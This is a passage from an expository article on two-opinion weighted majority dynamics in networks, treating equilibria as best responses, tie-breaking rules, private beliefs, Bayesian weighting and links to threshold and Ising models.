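# Binary opinion dynamics under weighted majority influence, and their equilibria as best responses

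## Two opinions on a weighted network: the basic model

Opinion dynamics is the mathematical study of how opinions in a group change as its members influence one another. Sociologists, physicists, economists and computer scientists all work on it, and according to *Opinion Dynamics* (Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan, 2025), each discipline has built similar models in its own vocabulary. Most of the models represent people as points in a network and each person's opinion as a number, with a rule that determines how that number responds to the opinions nearby.

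In one of the simplest models of opinion dynamics, each person holds one of two opinions and adopts whichever has more influence behind it among the people they listen to. *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (Mossel and Tamuz, 2014) traces work on the equal-weight version back to the 1940s, in biophysics, psychology and combinatorics. Game theorists derive the same rule by assuming that people want to agree with those around them. Following the weighted majority is then each person's best response, and the states in which nobody changes their mind are the Nash equilibria of the game.

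### Agents, weights and signals

The model has a fixed set of agents, which might stand for voters, committee members or firms choosing a technical standard. Agent i has an opinion x_i, which is either 0 or 1. The numbers label two options, such as "no" and "yes", and neither option is better than the other. Each agent displays its opinion as its signal, and its neighbours see nothing else.

Economists also use "signal" in a different sense, to mean a piece of evidence about some fact. Mossel and Tamuz give every agent a private signal of this kind and ask whether the group as a whole finds out the truth. In the basic model, an opinion is a position that an agent takes, agents care only about who else takes it, and there is no fact to find out.

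Agents give different neighbours different weights. The influence weight w_ij ≥ 0 measures how much agent j's signal counts for agent i. Agent j is a neighbour of i when w_ij is positive, and i ignores j when it is zero. The social psychologist John French used a similar picture in the 1950s, drawing an arrow from j to i wherever, in the words of *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017), "agent j's opinion is displayed to agent i". In the basic model the weights are symmetric (w_ij = w_ji), so two agents influence each other equally, and no agent is its own neighbour.

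Many authors rescale the weights so that each agent's weights add up to 1. *Robust Action Clusters and Cascades in Opinion Dynamics with Heterogeneous Action Thresholds* (Munif, Couthures and colleagues, 2026) does this, so w_ij becomes the share of i's attention that goes to j. Rescaling never changes what an agent chooses, because it multiplies the weight on both opinions by the same factor. But it can hide symmetry. Suppose two agents influence each other with weight 1, and one of them has two neighbours of weight 1 while the other has three. After rescaling, the link between them has weight 1/2 in one direction and 1/3 in the other. Symmetry is important for proving that the process settles down, so keeping the original weights is safer.

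### The weighted majority rule

Take one agent, i, and add up the weights of its neighbours according to what they display:

W1 = the sum of w_ij over all neighbours j showing 1

W0 = the sum of w_ij over all neighbours j showing 0

The weighted majority rule is then:

- if W1 > W0, agent i adopts opinion 1;
- if W1 < W0, agent i adopts opinion 0;
- if W1 = W0, agent i keeps the opinion it has.

One neighbour can outweigh several others. An agent whose three neighbours have weights 5, 2 and 2 follows the first even when both of the others disagree with that neighbour, since 5 exceeds 4. The margin makes no difference, so 5 against 4 has the same effect as 9 against 0.

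The third line is a modelling choice, and authors differ on it. Shirzadi and colleagues use the rule above in their majority model, and also define a "random majority" variant in which an agent facing a tie tosses a coin. In Serge Galam's model of small groups discussing a reform, an evenly split group rejects the reform, on the assumption that ties favour the status quo. Mossel and Tamuz avoid ties by counting each agent among its own neighbours and assuming that the total is odd. Keeping the current opinion is the convenient choice here, for a reason explained below.

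The rule also has no memory. An agent's state is only its current opinion, so an agent who chose 1 by a narrow margin is in the same state as one whose neighbours all agree on 1. Either will switch as soon as the weighted majority favours the other opinion. Munif and colleagues study a richer model in which each agent has a private opinion anywhere between −1 and 1, changes it gradually, and displays only a coarse version of it, such as a vote or a rating.

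### Best responses, equilibria and states of rest

To treat this as a game, suppose an agent incurs a penalty for each neighbour it disagrees with, equal to that neighbour's influence weight. An agent's best response is the opinion that gives it the lowest total penalty, given the others' current opinions. With two opinions, this is the one held by the weighted majority of its neighbours. Chierichetti, Kleinberg and Oren (2013), in *On Discrete Preferences and Coordination*, make the same observation for a slightly larger game, in which each agent also has a fixed private belief that counts in the tally alongside its neighbours' opinions. The basic model has no private beliefs.

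An equilibrium (short for pure Nash equilibrium) is an assignment of opinions to all agents in which each agent's opinion is a best response, so no agent can lower their cost by switching alone. The equilibrium is strict if no agent is indifferent, meaning that none faces a tie.

An equilibrium is static, so defining the dynamics also requires specifying when each agent revises its opinion. In asynchronous updating, one agent applies the rule at each step, chosen, for example, in a fixed order or at random. In synchronous updating, all agents apply the rule at the same time, based on the same current state.

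An example with two agents shows how the process and the game are related. Let A and B influence each other with weight 1. If both show 0, each has W0 = 1 and W1 = 0, so both stay at 0 under the rule. Likewise, if both show 1, both stay at 1. If A shows 0 and B shows 1, then A has W1 = 1 and W0 = 0 and would switch to 1, while B would switch to 0. The fourth state is the mirror image. The process can therefore rest only in the two states where A and B agree. These are also the only states in which neither agent could do better by switching alone. An agent that agrees with its neighbour has a loss of 0, which would rise to 1 if it switched, and an agent that disagrees has a loss of 1, which would fall to 0. The resting states and the equilibria coincide because both depend on the same comparison of W0 with W1.

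In general, a state is at rest if the rule leaves every agent's opinion unchanged. Agent i keeps its opinion when that opinion has at least as much weight behind it as the other one, since i doesn't switch in a tie. This is also the condition for i's opinion to be a best response. A state is therefore at rest exactly when it is an equilibrium, since both require the same inequality to hold for each agent.

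Ye, Zino and Cao (2026), in *Awareness in collective decision-making*, state this equivalence for best-response processes in general. However, it depends on the tie rule. For example, if four agents in a ring with equal weights hold opinions 0, 0, 1, 1 in order, each agent has one neighbour with opinion 0 and one with opinion 1. Every agent therefore faces a tie, and the state is an equilibrium, though not a strict one. If agents keep their opinions in a tie, the state stays the same. If they toss coins, it will eventually change, even though no agent gains by switching. The tie rule doesn't matter for strict equilibria, because no agent faces a tie.

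The order in which agents move doesn't affect which states are equilibria, since nobody wants to move in an equilibrium, but it strongly affects how the agents get there. If A starts at 0 and B at 1, both end at 1 when A moves first and at 0 when B moves first. If they move together, they swap opinions at every step, forever. Munif and colleagues find the same endless switching between two agents in their model with gradual private opinions, so it doesn't depend on agents jumping straight from one side to the other.

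### Six agents in two triangles

Two agents are too few to show lasting disagreement, so this example uses six. Agents 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle, each influencing the other two with weight 1. Agents 4, 5 and 6 form a second triangle with the same weights. A single link joins agents 3 and 4, with weight w in both directions. Ye and colleagues use this network, with equal weights on all links, to show that agents can agree locally while the population stays divided. Letting w vary makes the example more useful because w measures how strongly the two groups are connected.

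Here is one update by hand, with w = 1. Agents 1, 2 and 4 start at opinion 1, and agents 3, 5 and 6 start at 0.

| Agent | Opinion now | Neighbours showing 1 | W1 | W0 | Next opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 (tie) |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (tie) |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 2, 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | none | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 (tie) |
| 6 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 (tie) |

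Only agents 3 and 4 want to switch opinions. If everyone updates together, they both switch, and the first triangle ends up entirely at 1 and the second entirely at 0. No one wants to switch after that, because agents 3 and 4 each have weight 2 for their current opinion and weight 1 against it, and the other four agents have neighbors who all agree with them. This is a strict equilibrium, and a split one, since both opinions survive.

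Updating one agent at a time from this start gives the same outcome. If agent 3 goes first, agent 4 still has two neighbours at 0 against one at 1, and switches when its turn comes. If agent 4 goes first, agent 3 still has two neighbours at 1 against one at 0, and also switches. The result in the table depends on the tie rule, however, because four of the six agents face a tie, and any of them might have flipped if ties were settled by coin toss.

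### Votes and averages

The best-known models of opinion dynamics let opinions take any value on a scale. In the model that goes back to French in 1956 and the statistician Morris DeGroot in 1974, an agent's next opinion is the weighted average of the current opinions of those it listens to. With each agent's weights scaled to add up to 1, the formula is

x_i(t+1) = the sum of w_ij · x_j(t) over all j,

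where t counts the rounds. Mei, Bullo and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking the Micro-Foundation of Opinion Dynamics*, stress how little it takes for this process to end in consensus. It is enough that every agent can reach every other through some chain of influence and that the chains do not lock the group into a regular cycle. They regard this as a bold prediction from a very mild condition.

Suppose the two triangles start in the split state, with agents 1, 2 and 3 at 1 and the rest at 0, and w = 1. Under the majority rule, no agent ever changes its opinion. Under averaging, agent 3 gives a third of its attention to agent 4, so it falls to 2/3 in the first round, while agent 4 rises to 1/3. In the second round, agents 1 and 2 fall to 5/6 because they listen to agent 3. The single link between the groups eventually brings all six agents to 1/2.

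Mei and colleagues attribute this to a feature of averaging that they find unrealistic: an opinion pulls harder the further away it is. One agent who keeps moving to ever more extreme positions can drag the whole group along. With only two opinions, no agent can keep moving further away. A neighbour either agrees or disagrees, and the pull of one who disagrees is just its influence weight.

A plainer reason for working with two opinions is that 1/2 is often not an available choice. Chierichetti and colleagues mention firms choosing among existing technologies and people deciding which candidate to endorse. Ferraioli, Goldberg and Ventre (2013), in *Decentralized Dynamics for Finite Opinion Games*, give the example of elections, where a voter's beliefs may fall anywhere on a spectrum but the ballot lists only a few parties. Chierichetti and colleagues concede that somebody may create a compromise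 option given enough time, and their argument for a fixed list holds only for the shorter period in which the agents are choosing. Averaging remains the natural model for other questions, such as guessing the weight of an ox or deciding what share of a budget to spend on something, which are examples from Grabisch and Rusinowska (2020), *A Survey on Nonstrategic Models of Opinion Dynamics*.

### What an analyst has to work out

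A model of this kind raises a series of questions, and the later ones mostly depend on the earlier ones.

1. What must agents want for the weighted majority rule to be their best response, and what happens to the rule when they also have private beliefs?
2. How does the rule translate into the older threshold and majority models, so that theorems about those carry over?
3. Which states are equilibria? In the two triangles, how large can w become before the split state gives way?
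4. If agents move one at a time, does the process always stop, and how long can it take?
5. If all agents move at once, when does it stop, and when does it alternate as A and B do?
6. What is left of the answers if i listens to j but j does not listen to i, or if an agent would rather differ from a neighbour than match it?
7. Where several equilibria exist, which of them does a given starting state lead to?
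8. How much disagreement do the agents put up with in that equilibrium, compared with the best state open to them?
9. Do people choose this way? Mossel and Tamuz doubt that models of this sort tell us much about real networks and would treat them as allegories at most. That is a fair default, and only data on human choices could shift it.

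## Deriving the weighted majority rule from what agents want

Penalising an agent for each neighbour it disagrees with gives the majority rule directly, but many other cost functions give the same rule. The best known of these comes from the averaging model.

### From averages to votes

Bindel, Kleinberg and Oren (2012), in *How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?*, treat averaging as a way of keeping a cost low. Leaving private beliefs aside for the moment, agent i's cost of holding opinion x_i is

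the sum over its neighbours j of w_ij · (x_i − x_j)².

Agent i's cost is lowest where its derivative with respect to x_i is zero, which means that the sum of w_ij · (x_i − x_j) over its neighbours j is zero. Solving for x_i gives the weighted average of the neighbours' opinions, so averaging is a best response under this cost.

Now suppose the neighbours show only 0 or 1. The agent's neighbours again have weights 5, 2 and 2, and the first shows 1 while the other two show 0. Their weighted average is 5/9, or about 0.56. If the agent must also choose 0 or 1, it cannot choose 0.56. The cost is 5 for opinion 0 and 4 for opinion 1, so the agent chooses 1.

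In general, opinion 1 has cost W0 and opinion 0 has cost W1, so opinion 1 has the lower cost exactly when W1 > W0, which is the weighted majority rule. Rounding the average to the nearer of 0 and 1 gives the same rule, because the squared cost is symmetric around its minimum.

The square turns out not to matter. Mei and colleagues replace it with an arbitrary positive power, so that each neighbour contributes w_ij · |x_i − x_j|^r. An exponent r of 2 gives averaging, and r = 1 gives the weighted median, the opinion with at most half the weight on either side of it. Xu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and consensus analysis of a class of best-response opinion dynamics*, work through the whole range of exponents. For the agent above, with weight 5 on opinion 1 and weight 4 on opinion 0, the results are:

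| Exponent r | Best opinion if anything from 0 to 1 is allowed | Cost of 0 | Cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 (weighted median) | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 (averaging) | 0.56 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 5 | 4 |

When opinions lie on a continuous scale, agents want to compromise if the exponent r is above 1. If r is below 1, Xu and colleagues show that agents always adopt an opinion somebody already holds. With only two opinions, the exponent makes no difference, because 0 and 1 stay the same when raised to any positive power. We therefore can't tell from yes-or-no choices whether people mind distant opinions more than near ones.

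Ferraioli and Ventre, in *Social Pressure in Opinion Games*, go further by allowing any cost function for disagreeing with a neighbour, provided that the cost is higher for disagreeing than for agreeing. The costs don't even have to be added up in the basic model, because an agent whose discomfort is any increasing function of the total weight it disagrees with still prefers the opinion with less weight against it.

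Game theorists often start from payoffs instead. Suppose each pair of neighbours plays a coordination game in which an agent earns a if both show 1, b if both show 0, and nothing if they differ, multiplied by the influence weight. Showing 1 then earns a · W1 and showing 0 earns b · W0, so when a = b the best response is the majority rule. *Best response dynamics on random graphs* (2020) obtains majority dynamics this way, as a special case of a game with general payoffs. If a = 2 and b = 1, showing 1 is better whenever neighbours showing 1 have more than a third of the weight, so the agent follows a threshold rule instead of a majority rule.

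So the weighted majority rule assumes that an agent dislikes disagreement equally whichever opinion it holds, and that its neighbours' weights add together. An agent might reasonably count a married couple who always vote together as less than two separate neighbours, but the rule doesn't allow for that.

Mossel and Tamuz report a complaint economists make about simple behavioural rules: a modeller who may pick any rule can reverse-engineer any result. A sceptic could say the same about picking a cost function, but the complaint is weaker here because a wide range of cost functions gives the same rule. For the same reason, we learn little about why people follow the majority from seeing them do it.

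The agents are also short-sighted, and each one minimises its cost given the opinions currently shown, without considering what the others will do next. Suppose A would rather have both agents at 1 than both at 0, and B currently shows 0. If A expects B to switch to 1 soon, A does better to show 1 and accept the disagreement for a while. A best response doesn't take that expectation into account, because it depends only on B's current opinion.

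### Private beliefs

The averaging model that Bindel and colleagues study has a further ingredient, taken from the sociologists Friedkin and Johnsen: each agent has an internal opinion that never changes and that pulls on it along with the neighbours. Ferraioli and colleagues carry this over to two opinions. Agent i has a private belief b_i anywhere between 0 and 1, can display only 0 or 1, and pays

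(x_i − b_i)² + the sum over neighbours j of w_ij · (x_i − x_j)².

The best response takes a few lines:

- Showing 1 costs (1 − b_i)² + W0.
- Showing 0 costs b_i² + W1.
- Showing 1 is at least as cheap when (1 − b_i)² + W0 ≤ b_i² + W1.
- Since (1 − b_i)² − b_i² = 1 − 2b_i, this is the same as 1 − 2b_i + W0 ≤ W1.
- Writing W for the agent's total weight, so that W0 = W − W1, and rearranging:

**choose 1 if W1 ≥ W/2 + 1/2 − b_i.**

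At equality the agent is indifferent, and the formula as written gives 1. When b_i = 1/2, the formula reduces to the plain majority rule.

An agent's own belief has less effect when the neighbours' total weight W is larger. If b_i = 0.9 and W = 1, the threshold is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.9 = 0.1, so a tenth of the neighbours' weight on opinion 1 is enough. If W = 5, the threshold is 2.5 + 0.5 − 0.9 = 2.1, which is 42% of the neighbours' weight.

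The reason is clearer if we rewrite the inequality so that agent i chooses 1 when W1 + (2b_i − 1) ≥ W0. A private belief of 0.9 then has the same effect as an extra neighbour with weight 0.8 who always shows 1, and a belief of 0.2 has the same effect as one with weight 0.6 who always shows 0. This imaginary neighbour's weight is never above 1.

If the real neighbours all have weight 1, a private belief strictly between 0 and 1 only breaks ties. With five neighbours and a threshold of 2.1, the agent needs three of them at 1, just as it would without a belief. With four neighbours the threshold is 1.6, so two are enough, and the belief breaks the 2–2 tie.

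Rescaling an agent's weights doesn't affect its choice in the basic model, but it can once the cost includes a private belief. For example, the agent with five neighbours of weight 1 and b_i = 0.9 needs three of them. Rescaling the weights to 1/5 each without changing the belief term lowers the threshold to 0.1, so one neighbour is enough. To keep the behaviour the same, the modeller has to divide the belief term by 5 as well.

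A private belief also makes the threshold depend slightly on the exponent in the cost. Squared and absolute costs still give the same threshold, because (1 − b_i)² − b_i² and (1 − b_i) − b_i both equal 1 − 2b_i, but other powers give different thresholds. With W = 1 and b_i = 0.9, for example, cubed costs give a threshold of about 0.14 instead of 0.1.

### Discrete preference games

Ferraioli and colleagues fix the weight of the private belief at 1. Chierichetti and colleagues let it vary. In their *discrete preference games*, there is a finite list of options and a distance d between any two of them. Each agent i has a preferred option s_i, the one it would choose if it were alone, and it pays

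α · d(s_i, x_i) + (1 − α) · the sum over neighbours j of d(x_i, x_j).

The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how much agents care about their own preference compared with their neighbours' choices. All neighbours count equally, and α is the same for everyone.

With two options at distance 1, an agent who shows its preferred option pays (1 − α) for each neighbour who shows the other one. An agent who gives up its preference pays α, plus (1 − α) for each neighbour still showing the preferred option. Dividing by (1 − α), the agent sticks to its preference as long as

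neighbours showing the other option ≤ neighbours showing the preferred option + α/(1 − α).

An agent's own preference therefore counts as much as α/(1 − α) neighbours. That is zero neighbours at α = 0, where the game is pure coordination, one at α = 1/2, two at α = 2/3 and nine at α = 0.9. For example, if α = 2/3, an agent who prefers 0 and has ten neighbours will choose 0 when six of them choose 1, but will choose 1 when seven do.

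Because neighbours come in whole numbers, the agent's behaviour changes in steps as α rises. The preference counts as much as 1.2 neighbours at α = 0.55 and 1.9 at α = 0.65, but in both cases a margin of two neighbours is needed to override it. Changing α between steps doesn't change any agent's choice, but it does change the agents' total cost.

Chierichetti and colleagues present the two-option case as a network version of Battle of the Sexes, a textbook game about a couple who prefer different films but would like to go together. If her partner has settled on film B, a woman who prefers A will join him when α is below 1/2 and see A alone when it is above. Their paper also includes a variant that combines agents who have no preference of their own with "anchored" agents, such as media sources, who never change their choice. An anchored neighbour has the same mathematical effect on an agent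 as a private preference.

### Wanting to be right

An agent may follow its neighbours because it thinks they know something. Suppose the true answer is 0 or 1, each equally likely at the start, and each neighbour j has a private signal that is correct with probability p_j. The signals are independent, each neighbour displays the answer its signal indicates, and the agent knows every p_j. The agent wants to choose the answer that is more likely to be true.

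Each neighbour who shows 1 multiplies the odds in favour of 1 by p_j/(1 − p_j), and each neighbour who shows 0 divides the odds by the same factor. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Answer 1 is therefore more likely exactly when the neighbours showing 1 have the larger total of

w_j = log(p_j/(1 − p_j)).

This is a weighted majority rule, and no other rule has a lower probability of error under these assumptions. Berend and Kontorovich give a short proof in *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) and credit the result to Nitzan and Paroush's *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982).

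If those three heads have reliabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, their weights, using natural logarithms, are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. When the first head disagrees with the other two, the firm should follow the first, since 2.20 exceeds 0.82, and the odds that the first head is right are 4 to 1. An unweighted majority vote would give the correct answer 79% of the time, compared with 90% for the first head alone. It would take six people with reliability 0.6, all disagreeing with the first head, to outweigh that head's opinion.

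A neighbour who is right half the time gets weight 0. One who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, because the opposite of what they display is more likely to be true. If the agent has a private signal, the signal counts as one more vote with its own log-odds weight. If one answer was more likely from the start, the log of the initial odds enters the total as a constant, much as a private belief does in the cost model.

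Of these demanding assumptions, Berend and Kontorovich regard only independence as truly restrictive, because people who share sources also share mistakes. They devote most of their paper to a separate problem: the agent does not know the values of p_j and has to estimate them from track records. When the records are short, they analyse a cruder weight, the estimated reliability minus 1/2, which cannot make full use of a single outstanding expert. In the example above, the weights become 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, so four mediocre colleagues would tie with the expert instead of losing.

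Log-odds weights can be rescaled to be symmetric, as the basic model assumes, as long as everyone is right more than half the time and all listening is mutual. Before rescaling, the expert's opinion has weight 2.20 for a mediocre colleague, whose opinion has weight 0.41 for the expert. Multiplying all the weights that agent i applies by i's own log-odds, w_i, doesn't change i's choices, and it makes the weight between i and j equal to w_i · w_j in both directions. For this pair, that weight is about 0.89.

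### Why accuracy justifies only the first round

Rahimian and Jadbabaie (2016), in *Bayesian Learning without Recall*, apply this reasoning to a network. Each agent receives a private signal, displays its best guess, sees its neighbours' guesses and then guesses again, earning +1 for a correct guess and −1 for a wrong one. They prove that the fully rational second guess is a weighted majority of the neighbours' first guesses, with added terms for the agent's prior and the strength of its own private signal. Up to this point, agents who want to be right follow the same formula as agents who want to agree.

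They differ at the next update because the neighbours' second guesses, unlike their first, depend on what they learned from one another and from the agent as well as on their own private signals.

Suppose that, of the three heads, the expert first shows 1 and the other two show 0. The other two see this and switch to 1, because the expert's weight of 2.20 exceeds their combined 0.82. An agent that treated the three 1s now showing as new, independent reports would put the odds in favour of 1 at about 20 to 1. But the evidence hasn't changed, so the odds are still 4 to 1.

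That agent is overconfident but still picks the more likely answer. In other networks, an overconfident agent can pick the less likely one. Suppose an agent with no information of its own listens to four advisers. One has reliability 0.75 and weight 1.10, and listens to nobody. The other three each have reliability 0.6 and weight 0.41, and all listen to the same colleague, who has reliability 0.7 and weight 0.85. After one round, all three display whatever that colleague displayed. If the colleague displayed 1 and the independent adviser displays 0, the agent counts 1.22 for opinion 1 and 1.10 for opinion 0, and chooses 1. But the three advisers are relaying a single report with weight 0.85, so 0 is the better answer judging by the current display.

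This kind of dependence is hard to avoid. *Efficient Bayesian Social Learning on Trees* (2011) has to account for it even on a tree, where an agent's neighbours are connected only through the agent, because when influence runs both ways, each neighbour's opinion partly reflects the agent's own.

Fully rational agents would allow for all of this, but the calculations become unmanageable, especially if the agents don't know the whole network. Rahimian and Jadbabaie therefore assume that agents apply the first-round formula in every round, as if each neighbour's latest opinion came straight from a private observation. The agents thus keep using the weighted majority rule out of habit after the first round, where it was correct. Such a group may settle unanimously on the wrong answer. In *Bayesian Heuristics for Group Decisions* (2016), Rahimian and Jadbabaie let agents announce their full beliefs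 instead of a single guess, and find the same overconfidence as in the example of the three heads, but on a larger scale. The group ends up ruling out the less likely answers entirely, however little data it started with.

A model with many rounds is therefore better justified if its agents care about agreeing with their neighbours. Their best response depends on the opinions their neighbours display now, whatever the reason for them, so the weighted majority rule is as good a response in the hundredth round as in the first. The equilibria in the rest of the analysis are those of the game in which agents want to agree.

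### Ties

When W1 = W0, both opinions have the same cost, so the cost function doesn't determine the tie rule. In the basic model, the agent keeps its current opinion, as it does in recent mathematical papers such as *Majority dynamics on sparse random graphs* (2026). Rahimian and Jadbabaie have an indifferent agent choose 1. *Graph-Based Generalization of Galam Model* (2023) notes that some later versions of Galam's discussion model break ties with a coin toss.

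*Majority dynamics and the median process* (2019) says that the choice of tie-breaking rule can have a "profound effect", and that on an infinite square grid, keeping and coin-tossing should lead to very different behaviour. Suppose a square block of 1s, at least two agents wide, is surrounded by 0s. Each agent has four neighbours. An agent at a corner of the block has two neighbours inside it and two outside, so it is tied, while agents along the sides have three neighbours inside. If agents keep their opinion in a tie, the block never changes. If they toss coins, a corner eventually flips to 0, which leaves the agents beside it tied too. The block may partly recover, but it can't grow past its original edges, because an agent just outside a straight side has only one neighbour in the block. Eventually the block disappears.

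Ties matter most where the weights are equal and the number of neighbours is even. If the weights are arbitrary real numbers, exact ties almost never happen. Ties also matter less where agents consult a fresh random sample of the population each time, as in *On the $h$-majority dynamics with many opinions* (2025). If the sample is large enough, the leading opinion's chance of winning the sample outright is at least an eighth of its chance of winning when ties count as possible wins.

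### An agent's own current opinion

Some models let agents count their own current opinion. Suppose agent i gives it weight v. If agent i displays 1, it then switches only if W0 > W1 + v. If v is tiny, this is the rule that agents keep their opinion in a tie. With an even number of neighbours, each of weight 1, v = 1 has the same effect. With an odd number, v = 1 makes ties possible.

*Majority Dynamics and Aggregation of Information in Social Networks* (2012) gives the example of a ring in which each agent counts its own opinion and those of its two neighbours. If two adjacent agents agree, they hold two of the three votes that each of them counts, so neither changes again. Stretches of alternating opinions gradually disappear, and the ring settles into fixed blocks of agents who agree.

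Larger values of v change the results more. With v above 1, agents A and B, who swapped opinions for ever in the basic model, keep their opinions and disagree for ever. That state is at rest, but it isn't an equilibrium of the original game, because either agent would lower its disagreement cost by switching. With self-weight, the resting states differ from the equilibria unless the modeller adds a cost of changing one's mind to the game. An agent's cost then depends on its past as well as on everyone's current opinions.

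Self-weight also differs from a private belief, which always pulls towards the same opinion. Self-weight favours whichever opinion the agent currently holds, so an agent who switches from 0 to 1 will then resist going back. Xu and colleagues include a third form of stubbornness, in which agents move only part of the way towards their best response at each step. This isn't possible with two opinions, because there is no intermediate opinion to move to.

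### More than two options

With three or more options, the best response depends on whether the options are ordered. Suppose there are three parties, left, centre and right. If all disagreements are equally bad, an agent's cost is the total weight of everyone who chooses a different party, so its best response is to join the party with the most weight. This is the plurality rule, and Ferraioli and Ventre use a cost of this kind. If the parties sit at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line and the cost is the distance, the best response is the weighted median. If the cost is the distance squared, the agent picks the party nearest to the weighted average.

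| Weight on left, centre, right | All disagreements equal | Distance | Distance squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 3 | left | centre | centre |
| 5, 0, 4 | left | left | centre |

In the second row, an agent with squared costs chooses a party that none of its neighbours support. The exponent therefore affects the agent's choice here, although it made no difference with two options.

A weighted median can be found by taking a two-option weighted majority vote at each point between neighbouring options. The median is above the point when more than half of the weight is. In the first row of the table, 5 of the 9 units of weight lie to the right of left and 3 lie to the right of centre, so the agent is at centre. *Majority dynamics and the median process* uses this reduction to show that opinions under the median rule converge because the corresponding majority votes do.

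Chierichetti and colleagues extend the median to options that form a tree, such as university subjects, where biology and physics both belong to science and genetics belongs to biology. A student might like to choose a subject close to her friends' choices. On a tree, a median is a point such that no branch leading away from it holds more than half of the weight. With two options, the median is again the weighted majority.

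The plurality rule doesn't reduce to majority votes in this way. In the first row, left wins with 4 units out of 9, so an agent can stay with an opinion that has less than half of the weight behind it. Many results for two opinions rely on an agent having at least half of its weight on its own side, and these need new proofs for unordered options. *On Finding Pure Nash Equilibria of Discrete Preference Games* (2022) gives one such proof, for how quickly agents reach an equilibrium when they move one at a time.

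## Translating the rule into threshold and majority models

With two options, the weighted majority rule is a threshold rule in which an agent chooses 1 when enough of its neighbours' weight is on 1, with the threshold set at half. Physicists, sociologists and economists developed threshold rules separately, and each group proved theorems about its own version. Many of those theorems also hold for the weighted majority rule if the two models agree on a few details, especially how ties are broken, when each agent updates, and whether an agent can switch back.

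### Thresholds and payoffs are interchangeable

Adam, Dahleh and Ozdaglar (2012), in *On Threshold Models over Finite Networks*, give each agent i its own number q_i between 0 and 1. For each neighbour, agent i earns q_i if both show 0, 1 − q_i if both show 1, and nothing if they differ. Suppose that i has d_i neighbours and m of them show 1. Then:

- showing 1 earns m · (1 − q_i);
- showing 0 earns (d_i − m) · q_i;
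- showing 1 earns more when m − m·q_i > d_i·q_i − m·q_i;
- the term m·q_i cancels, which leaves **m > q_i · d_i**.

So agent i plays 1 exactly when more than a share q_i of its neighbours do. For example, an agent with eight neighbours and q_i = 0.3 needs at least three of them to play 1, since 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. With three neighbours playing 1, the agent earns 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 from playing 1 and 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 from playing 0, so it plays 1. With two, it earns 1.4 from playing 1 and 1.8 from playing 0, so it plays 0.

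The algebra is the same with influence weights in place of head counts, and the condition becomes W1 > q_i · W, where W is the agent's total weight. Setting q_i = 1/2 gives the weighted majority rule. Conversely, for any share q_i we can write down payoffs that produce it, so a modeller can start from either thresholds or payoffs and get the same behaviour.

These payoffs look special because an agent earns nothing from a mismatch, but Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, shows that this costs no generality. Let u(a, b) be the payoff from showing a to a neighbour who shows b, and suppose that matching is always better than mismatching. The threshold share is then

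q = [u(0,0) − u(1,0)] / ([u(0,0) − u(1,0)] + [u(1,1) − u(0,1)]).

The threshold depends on what an agent loses by mismatching, not on which consensus pays more. Suppose two firms earn 5 each if both use technology 1 and 4 each if both use technology 0. If they use different technologies, the firm on 1 earns 1 and the firm on 0 earns 3. The formula gives q = 3/(3 + 2) = 0.6. Everyone would be better off on technology 1, but a firm needs 60% of its partners there before it will switch, because it loses so much by being alone on 1.

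Because neighbours come in whole numbers, Adam and colleagues replace the share with an integer k_i and let an agent choose 1 when at least k_i neighbours do. In the example above, k_i is 3. They also allow k_i = 0, for agents who always show 1, and k_i larger than the number of neighbours, for agents who always show 0. A strong private belief can produce k_i = 0, but pure coordination payoffs can't, since showing 1 earns nothing when no neighbour shows it. For example, with b_i = 0.9 and a total neighbour weight of 0.5, the threshold is 0.25 + 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.15, so the agent shows 1 whatever its neighbours do.

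A tied agent adopts 0 in Adam and colleagues' model and 1 in Morris's, but keeps its current opinion in the basic model. A single fixed threshold can't express the basic model's rule, because an agent switches to 1 only if more than half the weight is on 1, and to 0 only if less than half is. The tiny self-weight described earlier solves this problem, and the extended model of Adam and colleagues allows self-weights.

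### Where the rule came from

The oldest ancestor is a model of magnets. As Shirzadi and colleagues recount, Wilhelm Lenz proposed in 1920 that atomic magnets can point only up or down. In 1925 his student Ernst Ising added the assumption that neighbouring ones prefer to line up, and solved the case of atoms in a row. Physicists call each atomic magnet a spin and write its state as s_i = +1 or −1. The energy of a whole state, with the strength of alignment set to 1, is

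− (sum over linked pairs of w_ij · s_i · s_j) − B · (sum of all s_i),

where B is an outside magnetic field that pushes every spin the same way. The part of this that involves spin i is −s_i · (W1 − W0 + B), counting +1 as opinion 1. Spin i therefore lowers the energy by choosing +1 whenever W1 + B > W0. Without a field, this is the weighted majority rule. With one, B does what the term 2b_i − 1 does for an agent with a private belief, except that it is the same for everyone.

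In the usual simulation of the Ising model, the computer picks one spin at a time and sets it to +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2(W1 − W0 + B)/T)), where T is the temperature. If the weight on +1 leads by one unit and B is zero, the spin is set to +1 88% of the time at T = 1 and 99.97% of the time at T = 0.25. As T falls to zero, the spin always follows the weighted majority, and ties are broken at random with equal probability. Results on the zero-temperature Ising model therefore concern one-at-a-time updating with random tie-breaking, and where ties are common they can fail for agents who keep their opinion when tied.

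Computer scientists and mathematicians reached the rule through cellular automata, which are networks of simple units that all update together by a fixed local rule. An automaton whose units copy the majority of their neighbours is the equal-weight model with simultaneous updating. Adam and colleagues credit an earlier paper on automata with analysing the same threshold dynamics and showing, as they do, that the process ends at rest or in a two-cycle.

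The key paper in sociology is *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978), which adapts the idea of a threshold from Thomas Schelling's models of residential segregation. In Schelling's models, people leave a neighbourhood once enough others of their own colour have left. In Granovetter's main illustration, people decide whether to join a riot, and joining becomes safer as more people riot. A person's threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins.

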